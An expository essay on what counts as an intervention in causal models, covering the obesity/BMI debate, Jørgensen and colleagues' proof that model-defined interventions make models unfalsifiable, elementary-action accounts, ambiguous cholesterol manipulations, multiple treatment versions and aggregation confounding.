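Nobody can identify an intervention without causal knowledge from some other source. Pearl's criterion avoids the regress because it doesn't define causation in terms of interventions, but applying it still requires knowing which mechanisms an action leaves unchanged. That knowledge should not come from the model being tested. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if it did, every model that fits the observational data could pass every experiment.

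### Does obesity shorten life?

Some statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation". In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman applied this idea to obesity. People can reach a body mass index (BMI) of 20 by exercise or by liposuction, for example, and their risk of death may depend on which they choose. In an observational study, nobody knows how each person reached that BMI. Hernán and Taubman therefore considered the outcome a person would have had "when assigned to a BMI of 20" to be "too vague a concept" (quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, 2016). On this view, the claim that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year has no clear meaning unless we specify how the obesity would have been prevented.

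Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity = x) was never meant to depend on how obesity is changed. It stands for the smallest change that gives obesity the value x, leaving intact the processes in the body that respond to it. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" increasing the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% and changing nothing else. Diet and exercise also affect health in other ways, but those are not effects of obesity. Anyone interested in a particular method can study its effect instead, such as the effect of do(diet = z).

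Pearl argues that the effect of smoking on cancer is useful to know even though no law or campaign can stop people from smoking. A government can ban cigarette advertising, but the effect of the ban on cancer depends on how easily advertisements influence people, which varies between societies. The effect of smoking on cancer is a more stable biological fact, and it helps to predict the results of many policies. If smoking did not cause cancer, neither a ban nor a tax could prevent cancer by reducing smoking.

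Pearl also points out that one can change the pressure in a tyre only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. We still talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is.

These arguments answer the worry about side effects better than the worry about vagueness. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (2017), a commentary defending Hernán's side, asks whether the people who lost weight would have lost it from the waist, the hips or both. Current evidence suggests that where they lose it affects their health. Lady Nature would also have to decide where the weight came off. Pearl accepts that BMI is a crude measure and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors, and he assumes that a model can include them all. He thereby concedes much of what Hernán and Taubman said about BMI, and the same difficulty affects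 other variables that summarise several quantities.

Hernán and Taubman's own standard is not precise either. Their example of a well-defined intervention is an hour of physical exercise a day. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) object in their *Authors' Reply* that different kinds of exercise affect the body differently, so an hour of exercise seems to them no better specified than the difference between a BMI of 35 and a BMI of 25. They add that if an intervention on obesity is just a surgical change to some other variable, such as exercise, one might as well imagine a surgical change to obesity itself.

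Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, doubts that a rigorous general definition is possible and makes the standard depend on the study. An intervention on X is well-defined for a study of Y if the effect of X on Y is definite enough under conceivable ideal interventions, and if researchers can work out that effect from the intervention they actually have, which need not be ideal. This seems a better standard than asking whether obesity can be a cause at all, because a description may be precise enough for one outcome but too vague for another.

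Researchers can also investigate the effect of weight loss without a perfect intervention. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to assign people at random to several treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. Each treatment might affect health by a route other than weight loss and so break Woodward's third condition. But if they all improved health by a similar amount, weight loss would be a more likely explanation than a different side effect for each treatment. If the results differed, researchers would have to report each treatment's effect separately or find out why.

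### Interventions that nobody could carry out

Few people in this dispute think that an intervention must be something humans can do. Broadbent and colleagues criticised the potential-outcomes approach, which Hernán uses, for seeming to require this. VanderWeele, Hernán and others replied that an intervention must be well defined, but that people need not be able to carry it out.

Woodward does not require an intervention to be physically possible either. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physically possible way to intervene on it. Any process that moved the moon might have to move some other massive object, whose own gravity would affect the tides and violate the third condition. For Woodward, it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon were further away and nothing else had changed.

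He does require the change to make sense. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We have no coherent idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so on this view there is no intervention on the variable. We could still write an equation in which an animal's type determines whether it is warm-blooded, and then set the type to "kitten". If that were enough for an intervention, being a kitten would be a cause of warm-bloodedness. Some people accept that conclusion, while others prefer to talk about genes and biochemical pathways, which scientists have a clear idea of how to change.

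A harder case comes from physics, where the spins of two entangled particles obey a conservation law. An equation therefore connects the spins, and setting one in the equation changes the other. But physicists commonly take certain theorems to show that nobody can use one particle to manipulate the other, and most deny that the relationship is causal. If they are right, an intervention requires more than being able to set a variable in an equation.

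People who agree that an intervention can be hypothetical may still disagree about what stays fixed. Pearl describes a proposal by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that the outcome of a hypothetical intervention must follow from the state of the universe and the laws of nature. VanderWeele doubts that changing a town's temperature meets this standard, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might have to change as well. Pearl would hold these at their current values and change only the town's temperature.

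A physically impossible intervention can still give a causal claim a definite meaning if we know what would change and what would stay the same, but an action that tests the claim has to be possible. We can't do the experiment on the moon, but Newton's theory makes up for that. Dong notes that such rigorous theories are rare outside the physical sciences, and that researchers in other fields are more likely to have partial knowledge of the mechanisms involved. Claims about the effects of obesity therefore depend much more on imperfect interventions such as diets and drugs, and on what researchers know about their side effects.

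## Can an experiment refute a causal model if the model defines what an intervention is?

Researchers who don't know an action's side effects may infer them from the causal model they are testing. If a prediction fails, they conclude that the action had a side effect, because according to the model, a proper intervention would have had the predicted result. Jørgensen and colleagues begin with a dialogue in which this reasoning prevents any experiment from refuting a model.

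Sofia, one of the speakers, holds that A causes B. In the earlier A → B model, A follows N(0, 1) and B is A plus noise, so setting B to 5 should leave A's distribution unchanged. But one available action always makes B equal 5 and A equal 1. One can defend the model by saying that this action also intervened on A, so the prediction did not apply.

The same defence can protect both Sofia's model and the rival B → A model from any result, even though they make different predictions about do(B = 5). If A follows N(2.5, 0.5) after an experimenter sets B to 5, as the rival model predicts, Sofia can say that the experimenter also gave A a new distribution. If A keeps the distribution N(0, 1), someone who believes that B causes A can say the same.

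### Validity and emulation

Sofia and her critic disagree about which intervention the action counts as. An interpretation of actions would settle this. It is a rule that takes an action and a list of interventions in the model, and returns the ones that the action counts as, which may be one, several or none. Leaving the system alone never counts as an intervention.

A model has interventional validity under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention has the effect the model predicts. One such action with a different effect refutes the model.

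Jørgensen and colleagues contrast validity with a weaker relation, emulation. A causal Bayesian network emulates a system if it gives the right distribution when nobody acts and if, for every available action, it contains some intervention, however complicated, that gives the distribution the action produces. Emulation is very easy to achieve. If a network has an arrow between every pair of variables and no cycles, its graph implies no independences that an action could violate. For each action, an intervention can then replace every mechanism with the conditional distribution that the action produces. Such a network can emulate any system whose distribution changes under every action, and with two or more variables there are several such networks. A → B and B → A both emulate Sofia's system, so emulation cannot show which of them is right.

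### The circular interpretation

The obvious interpretation copies the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as an intervention on certain target variables if:

- it gives each target the new mechanism that the intervention specifies;
- every other variable keeps the conditional distribution, given its parents, that it has in the model;
- the resulting distribution is Markov with respect to the model's graph.

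The last condition makes the distribution a product with one term for each variable, and the other two conditions determine every term. This product is the distribution the model predicts for the intervention. Conversely, an action that produces the predicted distribution meets all three conditions. So an action counts as an intervention if and only if the model predicts its effect correctly.

Every model that fits the observational data is therefore valid, whatever interventions are on the list, and no experiment can refute it. In Sofia's case, making B equal 5 counts as do(B = 5) only if A still follows N(0, 1), which is what the experimenter wanted to test. Woodward could answer the charge of circularity by saying that his definition does not require knowing the causal fact under test, but that reply does not work here.

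### Five requirements and an impossibility proof

It may seem that a more careful definition would avoid the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that one might want an interpretation to have:

- **D0:** An action that counts as an intervention gives the targets the mechanisms that the intervention specifies. Nothing counts as do(B = 5) unless it makes B equal 5.
- **D1:** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
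- **D2:** If an action counts as two interventions, the model predicts the same distribution for both.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- **D4:** If an action produces a distribution that is not Markov with respect to the graph, it does not count as any intervention. In other words, interventions do not create new dependencies.

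They then prove that any interpretation with properties D1 to D4 agrees with the circular one about every action that changes the distribution of the variables. The proof shows that if such an action counts as some intervention d, the model must predict its effect correctly.

1. By D4, the distribution that the action produces is Markov with respect to the graph, so it is a product of conditional distributions, one for each variable given its parents.
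2. Let b be the intervention that replaces every mechanism in the model with the matching conditional distribution. The model's prediction for b is then exactly what the action produces.
3. Add b to the list of interventions. By D1, the action counts as b. By D3, it still counts as d.
4. By D2, the model predicts the same distribution for d as for b. Its prediction for d is therefore correct.

So an action counts as an intervention only if the model gets the effect of that intervention right. By D1, it counts as every intervention on the list that meets this condition. Together these statements are the circular interpretation. The proof does not use D0, which follows from the other four for these actions. It leaves out actions that change nothing. D1 does not apply to them, because Jørgensen and colleagues require every intervention in a model to change the distribution.

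Suppose Sofia's critic insists that the action that made A equal 1 and B equal 5 was do(B = 5). The graph A → B implies no independences, so D4 does not rule this out. But the model's prediction for do(A = 1, B = 5) matches the result exactly, so by D1 the action also counts as do(A = 1, B = 5). By D3, this does not stop it from counting as do(B = 5). However, the model predicts different distributions of A for the two interventions, so by D2 the action cannot count as both. The critic therefore has to give up the claim, and anyone who accepts D1 to D4 must accept Sofia's defence.

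D1 is powerful because the model contains so many interventions. If an intervention could only set one variable to a constant, few actions would match one exactly, and b would not usually exist. Under the broader definitions, an intervention can replace any number of mechanisms with almost anything, so some intervention will fit whatever happens.

### Giving up a requirement

To make a model refutable, we have to drop at least one of D1 to D4. The table shows how four interpretations treat the action that makes A equal 1 and B equal 5, if we consider only hard interventions.

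| Interpretation | Requirement dropped | What the action counts as | Does it refute A → B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | None | do(A = 1, B = 5) | No |
| Perfect interventions only | D1 | do(A = 1, B = 5) | No |
| Single-node | D2 | do(A = 1), do(B = 5) and do(A = 1, B = 5) | Yes |
| Simplest action | D1 and D2 | Depends on the other available actions | Depends |

A perfect intervention makes its targets independent of their causes. If only perfect interventions count, Sofia can no longer explain a result by saying an action changed how B depends on A. Suppose that after some action, A follows N(3, 1) and B equals minus A plus noise. B still depends on A, so the action counts as a perfect intervention on A alone. The model predicts B will average 3, but B averages −3, so the model is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues use this interpretation to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes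 heart disease.

As the table shows, this does not help with the action in the dialogue, because do(A = 1, B = 5) is itself a perfect intervention. The interpretation can also refute a good model. Suppose a researcher randomises a drug and also puts the patients on a diet that changes how their weight responds to exercise. Weight still depends on exercise, so this counts as an intervention on the drug alone, and a good model may fail because of the diet. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model that emulates the system is valid if every available action matches a perfect intervention. If even one action matches a combination of perfect and imperfect interventions, with neither part redundant, the model fails for some list of interventions, and such actions may be hard to rule out.

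Under the single-node interpretation, an action counts as an intervention, whatever else it does, if it gives the targets the specified mechanisms, those mechanisms differ from the old ones, and the result is Markov with respect to the graph. Sofia may be right that the experimenter also intervened on A, but this no longer helps her, because the action still counts as do(B = 5) and A does not follow N(0, 1).

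The B → A model also fails, because it predicts that A will follow N(2.5, 0.5). A model with no arrow between A and B does not fit the observational data, because the two are correlated. So if do(B = 5) is on the list, a single action that sets both variables leaves no valid model of A and B. An interpretation this strict is only useful if every available action behaves like an intervention on one variable, in which case any model that emulates the system is valid.

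It can even favour the reverse of the causal direction that generated the data. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two variables, Z₁ and Z₂, that take the values 0 and 1. Z₁ is a fair coin flip, and Z₂ equals 1 with probability 0.6 if Z₁ is 1 and 0.4 if Z₁ is 0. Four actions are available, each of which changes both variables. The reversed model Z₂ → Z₁ fits the observational data equally well, and it predicts all four results correctly:

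| What the action does | Counts as | Prediction of Z₁ → Z₂ | Prediction of Z₂ → Z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets Z₂ to 1; Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.6 | do(Z₂ = 1) | Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.5 | Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.6 |
| Sets Z₂ to 0; Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.4 | do(Z₂ = 0) | Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.5 | Z₁ is 1 with probability 0.4 |
| Sets Z₁ to 1; Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 | do(Z₁ = 1) | Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.6 | Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 |
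| Sets Z₁ to 0; Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 | do(Z₁ = 0) | Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.4 | Z₂ is 1 with probability 0.5 |

Both models emulate the system, but only the reversed one is valid. The actions are finely tuned to produce this result, and one might exclude them for that reason. But someone who could take only these four actions would be better off using the reversed model.

Dropping D3 or D4 is less promising. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that violates only D3, by ranking interventions in a fixed order of preference, but they do not expect it to be useful. Under an interpretation that violates only D4, an experiment can refute a model by showing a dependence where the model's graph has no arrow. But it can never refute a model whose graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it could not decide between A → B and B → A.

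### Every available action matters

A model's validity depends partly on which actions people can take. If they can only leave the system alone, every model that fits the observational data is valid. Each additional action adds a test that the model could fail.

This is a problem for methods that infer a causal model from a few experiments. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, X and Y each follow N(0, 1) and have a correlation of ½. One experiment raises the mean of X to 1, and the mean of Y rises to ½. Another gives Y a mean of 1 and makes it independent of X, without changing the distribution of X. Researchers who know that both experiments were perfect interventions on single variables can infer that X causes Y.

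Now suppose someone finds an action that raises both means to 1 and leaves the correlation at ½. Under both the perfect-only and the single-node interpretations, this action counts as an intervention that raises the mean of X to 1. The model predicts a mean of ½ for Y, so its prediction is wrong. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines calculated how many experiments are enough to identify a graph, but identifying the graph does not guarantee that the model will correctly predict the effect of the next action. Such a guarantee requires an assumption about every action people might take, including those nobody has tried.

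### The simplest action

People often don't count an action as an intervention because it involves something unnecessary. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a sedentary person who wonders how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. Researchers could pay similar people to smoke a pack and measure their hearts before and after. If the participants also started exercising hard to protect themselves, the study would measure the combined effect of smoking and exercise.

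Asking the participants to keep everything else the same would not help. They cannot smoke without doing things like taking smoking breaks or carrying a lighter, and we would not want to hold their heart health fixed. The exercise is a problem because it makes their behaviour more complicated than smoking requires.

The simplest-action interpretation turns this into a rule. Each action has a complexity, and of the actions that count as a particular intervention under the single-node interpretation, only the simplest still counts, or several if they tie. If somebody can set B to 5 without touching A, and this is simpler than setting both, then setting both no longer counts as do(B = 5). Sofia's defence succeeds in that case, but for a reason that does not depend on her model. If no simpler action is available, her model fails.

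This interpretation is less strict than the single-node one and stricter than the circular one. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it gives the right result if complexity increases with the number of mechanisms an action changes. Under some technical conditions, a model that emulates the system is then valid for the interventions the actions carry out. But the number of mechanisms an action changes depends on the model. In the example with Z₁ and Z₂, every action changes two mechanisms in one model and one in the other. Measuring complexity by counting changed mechanisms would therefore bring back the circularity, so complexity has to be measured another way.

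Whether a model passes can depend on the choice of measure. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an example in which a figure can move to any of six positions. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are on the left, and 4, 5 and 6 are on the right. The reward is +1 at positions 1, 3 and 5, and −1 at the others. Without intervention, the figure moves to each position equally often.

A simple model includes only the side and the reward, with an arrow from side to reward. It predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3 for going left and 1/3 for going right, which matches the observational data. But there are many ways to go left, and one of them, always going to position 1, guarantees a reward of +1. Under the single-node interpretation, that guaranteed reward refutes the model.

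Under the simplest-action interpretation, the result depends on which way of going left is simplest. One measure of complexity is the inverse of the entropy of the figure's position, so the simplest action is the one that leaves the position most unpredictable. Another is the average number of steps the figure takes. Positions 2 and 5 are two steps away, and the rest are three steps away.

| Way of going left | Probability of +1 | Inverse entropy (in bits) | Average steps |
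|---|---|---|---|
| Always position 1 | 1 | Infinite | 3 |
| Always position 2 | 0 | Infinite | 2 |
| Position 1 or 3, equally often | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Position 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 2/3 | 0.63 | 2.67 |

If complexity is measured by inverse entropy, the simplest way to go left is to choose positions 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. The probability of a +1 reward is then 2/3, as the model predicts. The prediction for going right is also correct, so the model passes. If complexity is measured by number of steps, the simplest way to go left is always to go to position 2, where the reward is always −1. The model fails because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/3.

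Entropy seems the more sensible measure here, because "go left" does not specify a position. But the model passes partly because the figure normally chooses all positions equally often. Suppose instead that, when going left, it normally chose position 1 half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A model that fits the data would then predict +1 with probability 3/4 for going left. The simplest action by inverse entropy would still give 2/3, so the model would fail. Even a reasonable measure of simplicity may not match normal behavior.

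### Similar worlds and minimal changes

Philosophers have met the same problem with conditionals, sentences of the form "if p, then q". Sofia's prediction is a conditional: if somebody sets B to 5, then A will follow N(0, 1).

In mathematics, "if p, then q" usually means that p is false or q is true. On that reading, "if somebody sets B to 6, B will equal 5" would be true as long as nobody set B to 6. A stricter reading requires q to hold in every possible case where p holds. Sofia's prediction would then mean that A follows N(0, 1) under every available action that makes B equal 5, which is close to the single-node interpretation. But some of those actions may also set A to 0, and the prediction would require A to follow N(0, 1) even then.

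The philosophers Robert Stalnaker, in 1968, and David Lewis, in 1973, used arguments like this against the strict reading. In Lewis's example, a party would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had come. On their account, "if p, then q" is true if q is true in the possible world most like ours where p is true. The most similar world where Otto comes may be one where Anna stays at home, so both statements about the party can be true. If we measure similarity by the complexity of the action needed, we get the simplest-action interpretation.

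It is hard to say which imagined world is most similar to ours, because making it more similar in one respect can make it less similar in another. Lewis considers what would happen if kangaroos had no tails. If their tracks in the sand stayed as they are, something other than tails would have to make them. If their genes stayed the same, genes would have to control growth differently.

Pearl thinks that causal models avoid this difficulty. In a passage that Jørgensen and colleagues quote, he says that counterfactuals rest on mechanisms and not on "an abstract notion of similarity among hypothetical worlds". He is right about calculations within a model. To work out the effect of do(B = 5) in the A → B model, we replace one mechanism without comparing worlds. But we also have to decide whether a particular experiment carried out do(B = 5), and we cannot use the model to decide this without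 circularity.

Galles and Pearl suggested measuring how similar two worlds are by the smallest number of local interventions needed to turn one into the other. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this measure comes from the causal model, so it leads back to the circular interpretation.

### Defining causes by elementary actions

Another response is to start with actions and define causal direction in terms of them. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask what makes an action an intervention on only one variable. They imagine a box with several dials and the same number of knobs. If the dials show voltages, an engineer might open the box and trace the wires to find out which voltage each knob controls directly. This is much harder for a variable such as gross national product, which has no particular location. Treating the knobs as the only causes would mean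 giving up on understanding what happens inside the box.

Their proposal takes a set of "elementary" actions as given. X causes Y if every elementary action is of one of two types:

- it changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X;
- it changes the distribution of Y given X but not the distribution of X.

With more variables, a graph is valid if each elementary action changes the conditional distribution of only one variable given its parents.

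One of their examples comes from a real experiment in which a child places a ball on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed. An older child tends to place the ball higher, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the light barriers changes how the measured speed depends on position but not where the child places the ball. The starting position therefore causes the speed. Changing the distribution of speeds without changing the distribution of positions given speed would require making both kinds of change at once and matching them to each other.

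The definition gives stranger results elsewhere. Take an urn of red and blue balls. The elementary actions are exchanging a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and adding or removing a red ball. An exchange changes both numbers but keeps their sum the same. Adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of red balls. If the urn starts with b blue and r red balls, N₁ is the net number of exchanges from red to blue, and N₂ is the net number of red balls added, then

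blue = b + N₁,

red = r − N₁ + N₂ = (b + r) − blue + N₂.

By the definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. LiNGAM, a method that infers causal direction from non-normal data, gives the same answer if independent coin flips decide which actions take place. But an exchange treats the colours symmetrically, and it counts as an intervention on the blue balls only because the other actions affect the red ones. If people could add and remove blue balls instead, the causal direction would reverse.

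The direction of causation can also change with circumstances, as it does between the total amount of food a hutch of rabbits eats and the amount each rabbit eats. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while giving them an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is scarce, adding rabbits changes only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

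The definition can even conflict with the order of physical events. A customer at a cigarette vending machine pays before receiving a packet, yet under this definition the number of packets sold in a day causes the day's takings. This is because persuading some smokers not to buy changes both numbers, while a slight change in price changes only the takings.

These conclusions are easier to accept if they describe what people can do with a system and not what happens inside it. In *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, the published version of the paper, Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this consequence and locate causal relations at the interface between the system and an outside agent who can act on it.

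On this account, an experiment can refute a graph by showing that an elementary action changes two mechanisms. But one could always reply that the action was not elementary, so we need an independent way to decide which actions are. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think some actions are obviously more elementary than others, as with the ball track, but leave the general question open.

Jørgensen and colleagues consider the account similar to their single-node interpretation and raise two objections to it. They read it as requiring at least one action for every mechanism. Suppose a third variable affects both a treatment and an outcome, and the available actions change only who gets the treatment. On that reading, the graph would not be valid, even though it is useful for predicting the treatment's effects because the other mechanisms are stable.

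Their other objection is that the data may not show whether an action changed a conditional distribution. If X is always 0 before the action and always 1 afterwards, there is no value of X at which to compare the distribution of Y before and after. Jørgensen and colleagues instead compare the results with the mechanisms that the model specifies, which cover both values of X. The published version of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's paper also assumes that these conditional distributions are defined for values that never occur. This avoids the problem, but the observational data alone then do not determine the distributions.

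### Does scientific practice already settle the question?

Scientists routinely test causal claims without stating an interpretation of actions. One could object that they don't need to, because they already agree about what a proper experiment looks like. If participants in a smoking study took up exercise, any competent researcher would see the problem. The textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017), which Jørgensen and colleagues quote, explicitly states that refuting a causal model requires agreement about what a randomised experiment should look like.

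Jørgensen and colleagues accept that human intuition is sometimes good enough for useful causal modelling. When people's intuitions about what counts as an intervention agree, they supply an interpretation that does not come from the model, even if nobody has written it down. The impossibility result is therefore no reason to distrust an ordinary drug trial. But a failed prediction alone does not show whether the model or the interpretation is wrong.

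Researchers are less likely to agree on what counts as an intervention when the variables are unfamiliar. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that researchers share intuitions about interventions on a variable that an algorithm has constructed from data. They also point out that a language model may now propose experiments for a human scientist to carry out, and then judge whether the results refute a causal model. There is less reason to expect the language model and the scientist to share an unstated understanding of what it means to intervene "on B only".

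Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or by training it to follow a written set of principles. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that there is no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention. If the two methods had different effects on some other behaviour, one researcher could conclude that a causal model of honesty was wrong, while another could conclude that one of the methods had changed more than honesty. To avoid this disagreement, they would have to agree before the experiment on how much the training may change besides honesty.

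## What is an intervention on a variable that is made up of others?

What counts as an intervention is especially hard to agree on when a variable summarises several others, as body mass index does. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses the example of total cholesterol, which in its simplified story combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which prevents it. Researchers who know only about the total conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. But the diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of different diets give conflicting results.

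Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if setting a variable to a value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. Setting total cholesterol to a given level is ambiguous because many combinations of LDL and HDL add up to the same total.

### One total, many effects

Jørgensen and colleagues give a version with simple numbers. LDL and HDL are independent and each follow N(0, 1). Heart disease is a continuous score:

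total = LDL + HDL,

heart disease = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

Someone who measures only the total and heart disease will fit a model with an arrow from one to the other. The total has variance 2, and its covariance with heart disease is 2 − 1 = 1, so the slope is ½. The model predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise the average heart disease score by ½. The actual effect depends on how the total rises:

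| How the total rises by 1 | Change in average heart disease |
|---|---|
| LDL rises by 1 | +2 |
| HDL rises by 1 | −1 |
| Each rises by ½ | +½ |
| LDL rises by ⅓ and HDL by ⅔ | 0 |

Of these, only the equal split matches the prediction, because LDL and HDL vary equally in this population. When two people's totals differ by 1, each kind accounts for half the difference on average. If LDL had a variance of 3, the fitted slope would be 5/4, although LDL and HDL would affect the heart as before.

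An experimenter can discover the problem without knowing that LDL and HDL exist. If a drug raises the average total by 1 and heart disease by 2, the model has failed, unless we use the model to decide what counts as an intervention.

In the earlier antidepressant case, researchers who know the size of the drug's side effect might subtract it. But total cholesterol has no single effect to find, even after they subtract side effects. Holding LDL fixed while changing the total doesn't help, because that is an intervention on HDL. Dong points out that trials can conflict because of side effects or because the variable has no single effect, and that only the second is a reason to stop using the variable.

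### What the data can still show

Spirtes and Scheines work through an example in which LDL and HDL are each either low or high. Total cholesterol is medium if one is low and the other high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

One person in five has high HDL and, independently, two in five have high LDL, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 0.48. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could cut the rate to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on how the medium total is reached. Spirtes and Scheines consider it acceptable to report both numbers, to put probabilities on the different ways of reaching a medium total, or to answer "can't tell". It would be misleading to report one number as if it were the only possible result,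 as would happen with a randomised trial of a single drug. Nothing in the trial would indicate that a different drug might have the opposite effect.

Ambiguity can also mislead methods that infer causes from observational data. Suppose high HDL makes one disease more likely and high LDL makes a second more likely. Suppose also that researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease and both of these other diseases. The first and second diseases are independent, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. A standard method concludes that total cholesterol causes neither, because if it caused the first disease, whatever links the second disease to total cholesterol would also link the two diseases. Yet a drug that raised total cholesterol by raising HDL would increase the risk of the first disease from 0.2 to 0.9.

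Spirtes and Scheines propose keeping the method for this example but weakening some of its conclusions. "The total has no effect on the first disease" becomes "can't tell", while "neither disease causes the other" still stands.

Sometimes the data can support a definite effect. Suppose instead that the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high, whichever combination of components produces that total. Spirtes and Scheines then call the effect of the total on heart disease "determinate". The total's effect on the first disease is still ambiguous.

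The difference is visible in the measured variables. In the original example, among people with a medium total, about 36% of those with the first disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it, because the first disease is a sign of high HDL, which protects the heart. In the determinate case, the figure is 30% for both groups, because knowing more about HDL doesn't help predict heart disease once the total is known.

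The inference requires changing the usual faithfulness assumption, which rules out independences that the graph does not imply. Heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL, given the total, because two probabilities happen to be equal. The usual assumption would therefore exclude the determinate case, so Spirtes and Scheines make an exception for it. They also found examples where no simple reinterpretation of the method's output is both reliable and informative. The data contained a warning sign in each of those examples, but they had no proof that this would always happen.

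### Versions of treatment

Epidemiologists meet the same problem in the consistency assumption, which is that a person who received a treatment has the outcome they would have had if somebody had assigned them that treatment. This presupposes that there is only one such outcome. If three surgeons differ in how skillfully they perform an operation, "the outcome this patient would have had with surgery" may have three values.

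VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, the versions don't matter for that outcome, though they may matter for another. In practice the standard is looser, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) requires only that the versions not differ in ways that meaningfully change the effect.

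Different versions of a treatment often do have different effects. Livers for transplantation vary in quality, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) notes, whereas there is only one way of not receiving a transplant. VanderWeele and Hernán show that the usual estimate can still have a clear meaning. It compares what would happen if everyone had the treatment, each in the version they would then have received, with what would happen if everyone had the alternative, again each in the version they would then have received. Researchers don't need to know who received which version.

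Researchers need to adjust for anything that affects both the treatment and the version. A patient's health plan might influence whether they have surgery and which surgeon operates. Ignoring the plan can then bias the estimate, even if the plan affects health only through those two things. Randomising the treatment removes this problem.

A patient who can decide whether to have surgery but can't choose the surgeon needs this kind of average. It is also useful for policy, since the best surgeon can't perform every operation. But the average depends on how versions of each treatment are currently allocated. Surgery could be better on average than radiation even if a rarely used form of radiation would be better than surgery by any surgeon.

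Total cholesterol differs from the surgeon example because the version (the LDL and HDL levels) comes first and determines the treatment (the total). VanderWeele and Hernán also cover this case, using categories that researchers make from a finer variable, such as "at least 30 minutes of exercise a day" from minutes of exercise. If researchers have adjusted for everything that affects both the finer variable and the outcome, their estimate equals the result of an imaginary trial. In one arm, each person exercises for a length of time drawn at random from the times of similar people who do at least 30 minutes. In the other arm, the time is drawn from those of similar people who do less.

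They apply this to data on 229 older adults. People who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, after adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). The matching trial would have to assign people random degrees of loneliness, which VanderWeele and Hernán accept is unrealistic. Imagining the trial gives the estimate a precise meaning but doesn't show how to make people less lonely. VanderWeele and Hernán add that if we don't know what underlies a variable, it is hard to judge whether we have adjusted for the right things.

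### Confounding that depends on the implementation

How someone implements a high-level intervention can change the size of its effect. It can also determine whether two variables appear to be confounded, as *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows.

Their example has two identical shops, A and B, which each sell two products. Suppose the prices are $1 and $3, and the two products' daily sales are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance and a mean of 100 each. The owners want to know how total sales affect revenue. Nothing confounds the detailed model, since revenue is the sum of each product's sales times its price. On ordinary days, each extra sale goes with $2 of extra revenue on average, so on days when the total happens to be 220, revenue averages $440.

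Both owners now set total sales to 220. Shop A's owner copies the product mix of ordinary days with 220 sales. Shop B's owner leaves the first product alone and adjusts the advertising for the second until the total reaches 220. A third owner, whom Zhu and colleagues add later, sells only the first product.

| Owner | Average sales at $1 | Average sales at $3 | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
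| Shop A | 110 | 110 | $440 |
| Shop B | 100 | 120 | $460 |
| Third shop | 220 | 0 | $220 |

Shop A's result matches the ordinary days, so its owner concludes that nothing confounds sales and revenue. Shop B's owner finds that each extra sale brings in $3 and writes

revenue = 3 × total sales − 2 × sales of the first product.

On ordinary days, sales of the first product rise with the total, and for a given total, more of these sales means less revenue. They therefore behave like a confounder, and Shop B's owner concludes that the estimate of the effect from ordinary data was too low. The two owners have the same data and the same detailed model, and each is right about the effect of changing the total in their own way.

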